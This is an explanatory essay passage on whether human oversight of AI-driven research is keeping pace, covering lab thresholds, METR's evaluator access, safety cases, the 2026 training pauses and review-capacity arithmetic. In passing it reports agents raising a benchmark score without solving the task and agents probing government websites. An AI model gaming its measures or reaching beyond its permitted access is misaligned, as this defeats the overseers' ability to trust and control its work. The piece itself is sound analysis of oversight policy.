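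Bodkin and colleagues found in October 2026 that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed thresholds at which their published metrics would trigger limits. For example, the share of research that Claude leads could rise from 26 to 60 percent without requiring Anthropic to act. Both companies' safety frameworks do set thresholds for automated research. Anthropic's, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, is the compression of "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". OpenAI's "High" level is a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. Both thresholds concern how much models speed up research, so a laboratory could cross either one regardless of how well people oversee the work.

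Anthropic announced a 14-day wait after Bodkin and colleagues published their paper. The wait is a real limit, but it starts when the company finishes a new frontier model, regardless of the state of oversight at the time.

Reluctance to slow down may not be the only reason companies don't name a number. Bodkin and colleagues describe a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, yet researchers doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One argued that the more concrete the line, the less it has to do with the danger people fear. That is a fair objection to using any single number to measure catastrophic risk, but it applies less to a number for review capacity, which only has to show whether people are keeping up.

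### Who checks the evidence

A trigger is reliable only if the figures behind it are, and a laboratory usually produces those figures itself. In one such case, METR reviewed a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had had only that evidence.

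Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way the questions were framed. It had also found in its own research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In a survey of twenty people, one such mistake would shift the result by five percentage points, which could decide whether a threshold had been crossed. METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had looked for full automation and missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before that. It asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators.

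METR could find these problems because Anthropic had shared unpublished material with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slower pace so that risk prevention could keep up, and committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) describes the access as permanent. Amodei modelled the arrangement on bank supervisors who work among a bank's own staff. Evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers. Anthropic could remove sensitive details from their findings but could not delete a finding for being unfavourable, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

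By mid-October, six METR employees had access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Evaluators in the lowest of three access tiers still need the company's approval to publish. Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The restriction on architecture matters for research oversight because somebody outside the team should examine changes to a model's architecture.

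Six people also face the same volume as everyone else. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security specialist, who expects them to spend most of their capacity just keeping up. If all six spent 40 hours a week reviewing, at half an hour per contribution, they would get through 480 a week, fewer than even the invented laboratory produces. They would do better to check the laboratory's own figures, by running a planted-fault test themselves or auditing a random sample.

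Infobae raises a different objection, that letting others watch research does not slow it down. Evaluators who can publish their findings but cannot stop a training run can only tell the public that the laboratory has exceeded its limit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the promise of employee-like access has not fully held up in practice, partly because laboratories have intellectual property to protect.

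OpenAI has proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Work stops unless the developer can justify continuing, so unlike a trigger, a safety case does not depend on someone noticing a bad figure in time. The invented laboratory's case for its next training run might have to show that people had reviewed every high-stakes change and that the reviewers catch most planted faults.

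Nobody has much experience with such arguments. Bodkin and colleagues mention a published outline of a safety case for deploying powerful models that might be misaligned, but say no one has demonstrated such a case. METR's review shows how a report can reach a correct conclusion on weak evidence. A safety case could do the same, or reach a wrong conclusion. Mowshowitz worries that a company could easily game the related requirement to write risk reports. An independent reviewer would need enough time to read the argument and the power to reject it.

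### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has shown that a leading laboratory can pause its training. It halted part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) describes a broader pause in September, which OpenAI said it would lift only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

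Anthropic has postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next frontier model from November to January. NTV reports that no security breach prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety, alignment and auditing, and plans to move more than 100 others. The staff moves could matter as much for oversight as the delay, since they may add people who can review research.

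Other work can continue while training is paused. At the end of November, Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reported that both companies had taken steps to slow development but had kept releasing frontier models, including two from Anthropic that month. Anthropic then put further general releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Research agents can also keep working during a training pause. If the invented laboratory postponed a training run for six weeks without capping output, its backlog would grow by another 2,400 contributions before the run began.

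These pauses are good evidence that a company can interrupt training for a few weeks, but not that it could do so for a year while competitors continued. Nobody has published a comparison of oversight before and after the pauses.

### Whether people must stay in the process

Some researchers think people should step aside so that AI research can move faster. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes how Karpathy, an AI researcher, spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand. He then let an agent work on it overnight, and it found adjustments he had missed, some of which affected one another. In March 2026 he concluded that, where objective metrics exist, "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck".

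Several companies intend to go further. Chan and colleagues report that Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there is a more than 60 percent chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

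The International Dialogues on AI Safety demand that people approve and assist any self-improvement. Karpathy's work may meet this demand, although it seems to contradict it directly. He chose the model, the goal and the measure, and an agent searched for better settings, so one could say that he approved and assisted. The conflict is clearer when agents also choose the goal, or when a person only presses "approve" without assisting.

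Karpathy's argument depends on results that people can measure. For example, Anthropic has each new model try to make a small training program run faster without failing correctness checks. Anthropic reports a 52-fold speed-up from Mythos Preview, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Reading each of the agent's attempts would add little. But Karpathy says that models do worse at anything "softer", and a measured result can still depend on a soft question. The web-page filter's benchmark score can't show whether the comparison was fair, and the agents in Anthropic's alignment project found ways to raise their score without solving the problem. It seems reasonable to exempt work from a pace limit if people have tested its measure against cheating and a mistake would be easy to undo.

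Reliable AI review would weaken the case for a limit considerably. In the invented laboratory, about 1 percent of the contributions that the AI reviewer approves are faulty, compared with about 1.6 percent under a cap of 200 with human review alone. Without the cap, the laboratory gets three times as much work, but it also puts twice as many faulty contributions into use, six a week instead of three. In the earlier example, all six were faulty analyses.

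The argument from competition is that a laboratory that slows down alone only lets others overtake it. Anthropic accepts much of this, writing that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads but do little to start the wider deliberation that is missing. A credible slowdown would need several laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Each would also have to verify that the others had stopped, which is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Amodei's September plan would begin with companies in democratic countries and then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The companies would need an exemption from American antitrust law to coordinate. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months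 apart. Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and late November.

This is a strong argument against a long halt by one company. It is weaker against a cap on high-stakes work, under which the invented laboratory would lose 40 of its 600 contributions. Elon Musk suggested instead letting research continue but withholding new capabilities from the public. That would not improve oversight inside the laboratories, where the agents do their research. Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent serious incidents involved models that companies had not released.

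Legal limits have critics on both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the regulator and that established laboratories would end up writing the rules. Congressman Greg Casar thinks the plan does too little. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build such systems first and AI could bring great benefits, for instance in medicine.

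How long a delay is worth accepting depends on what it prevents. On the earlier figures, reviewing the web-page filter takes an hour and saves ten on average. If the laboratory loses four hours of work for each week without the filter, it should wait at most about two weeks for a review. For a large training run, suppose a serious flaw would force the laboratory to spend 90 days training again, and a delay for review has a 10 percent chance of preventing this. A delay of up to nine days is then justified. A six-week delay would need about a 47 percent chance to be justified on the same grounds, so anyone who defends a pause of that length is probably counting on it to prevent something much worse than a wasted training run.
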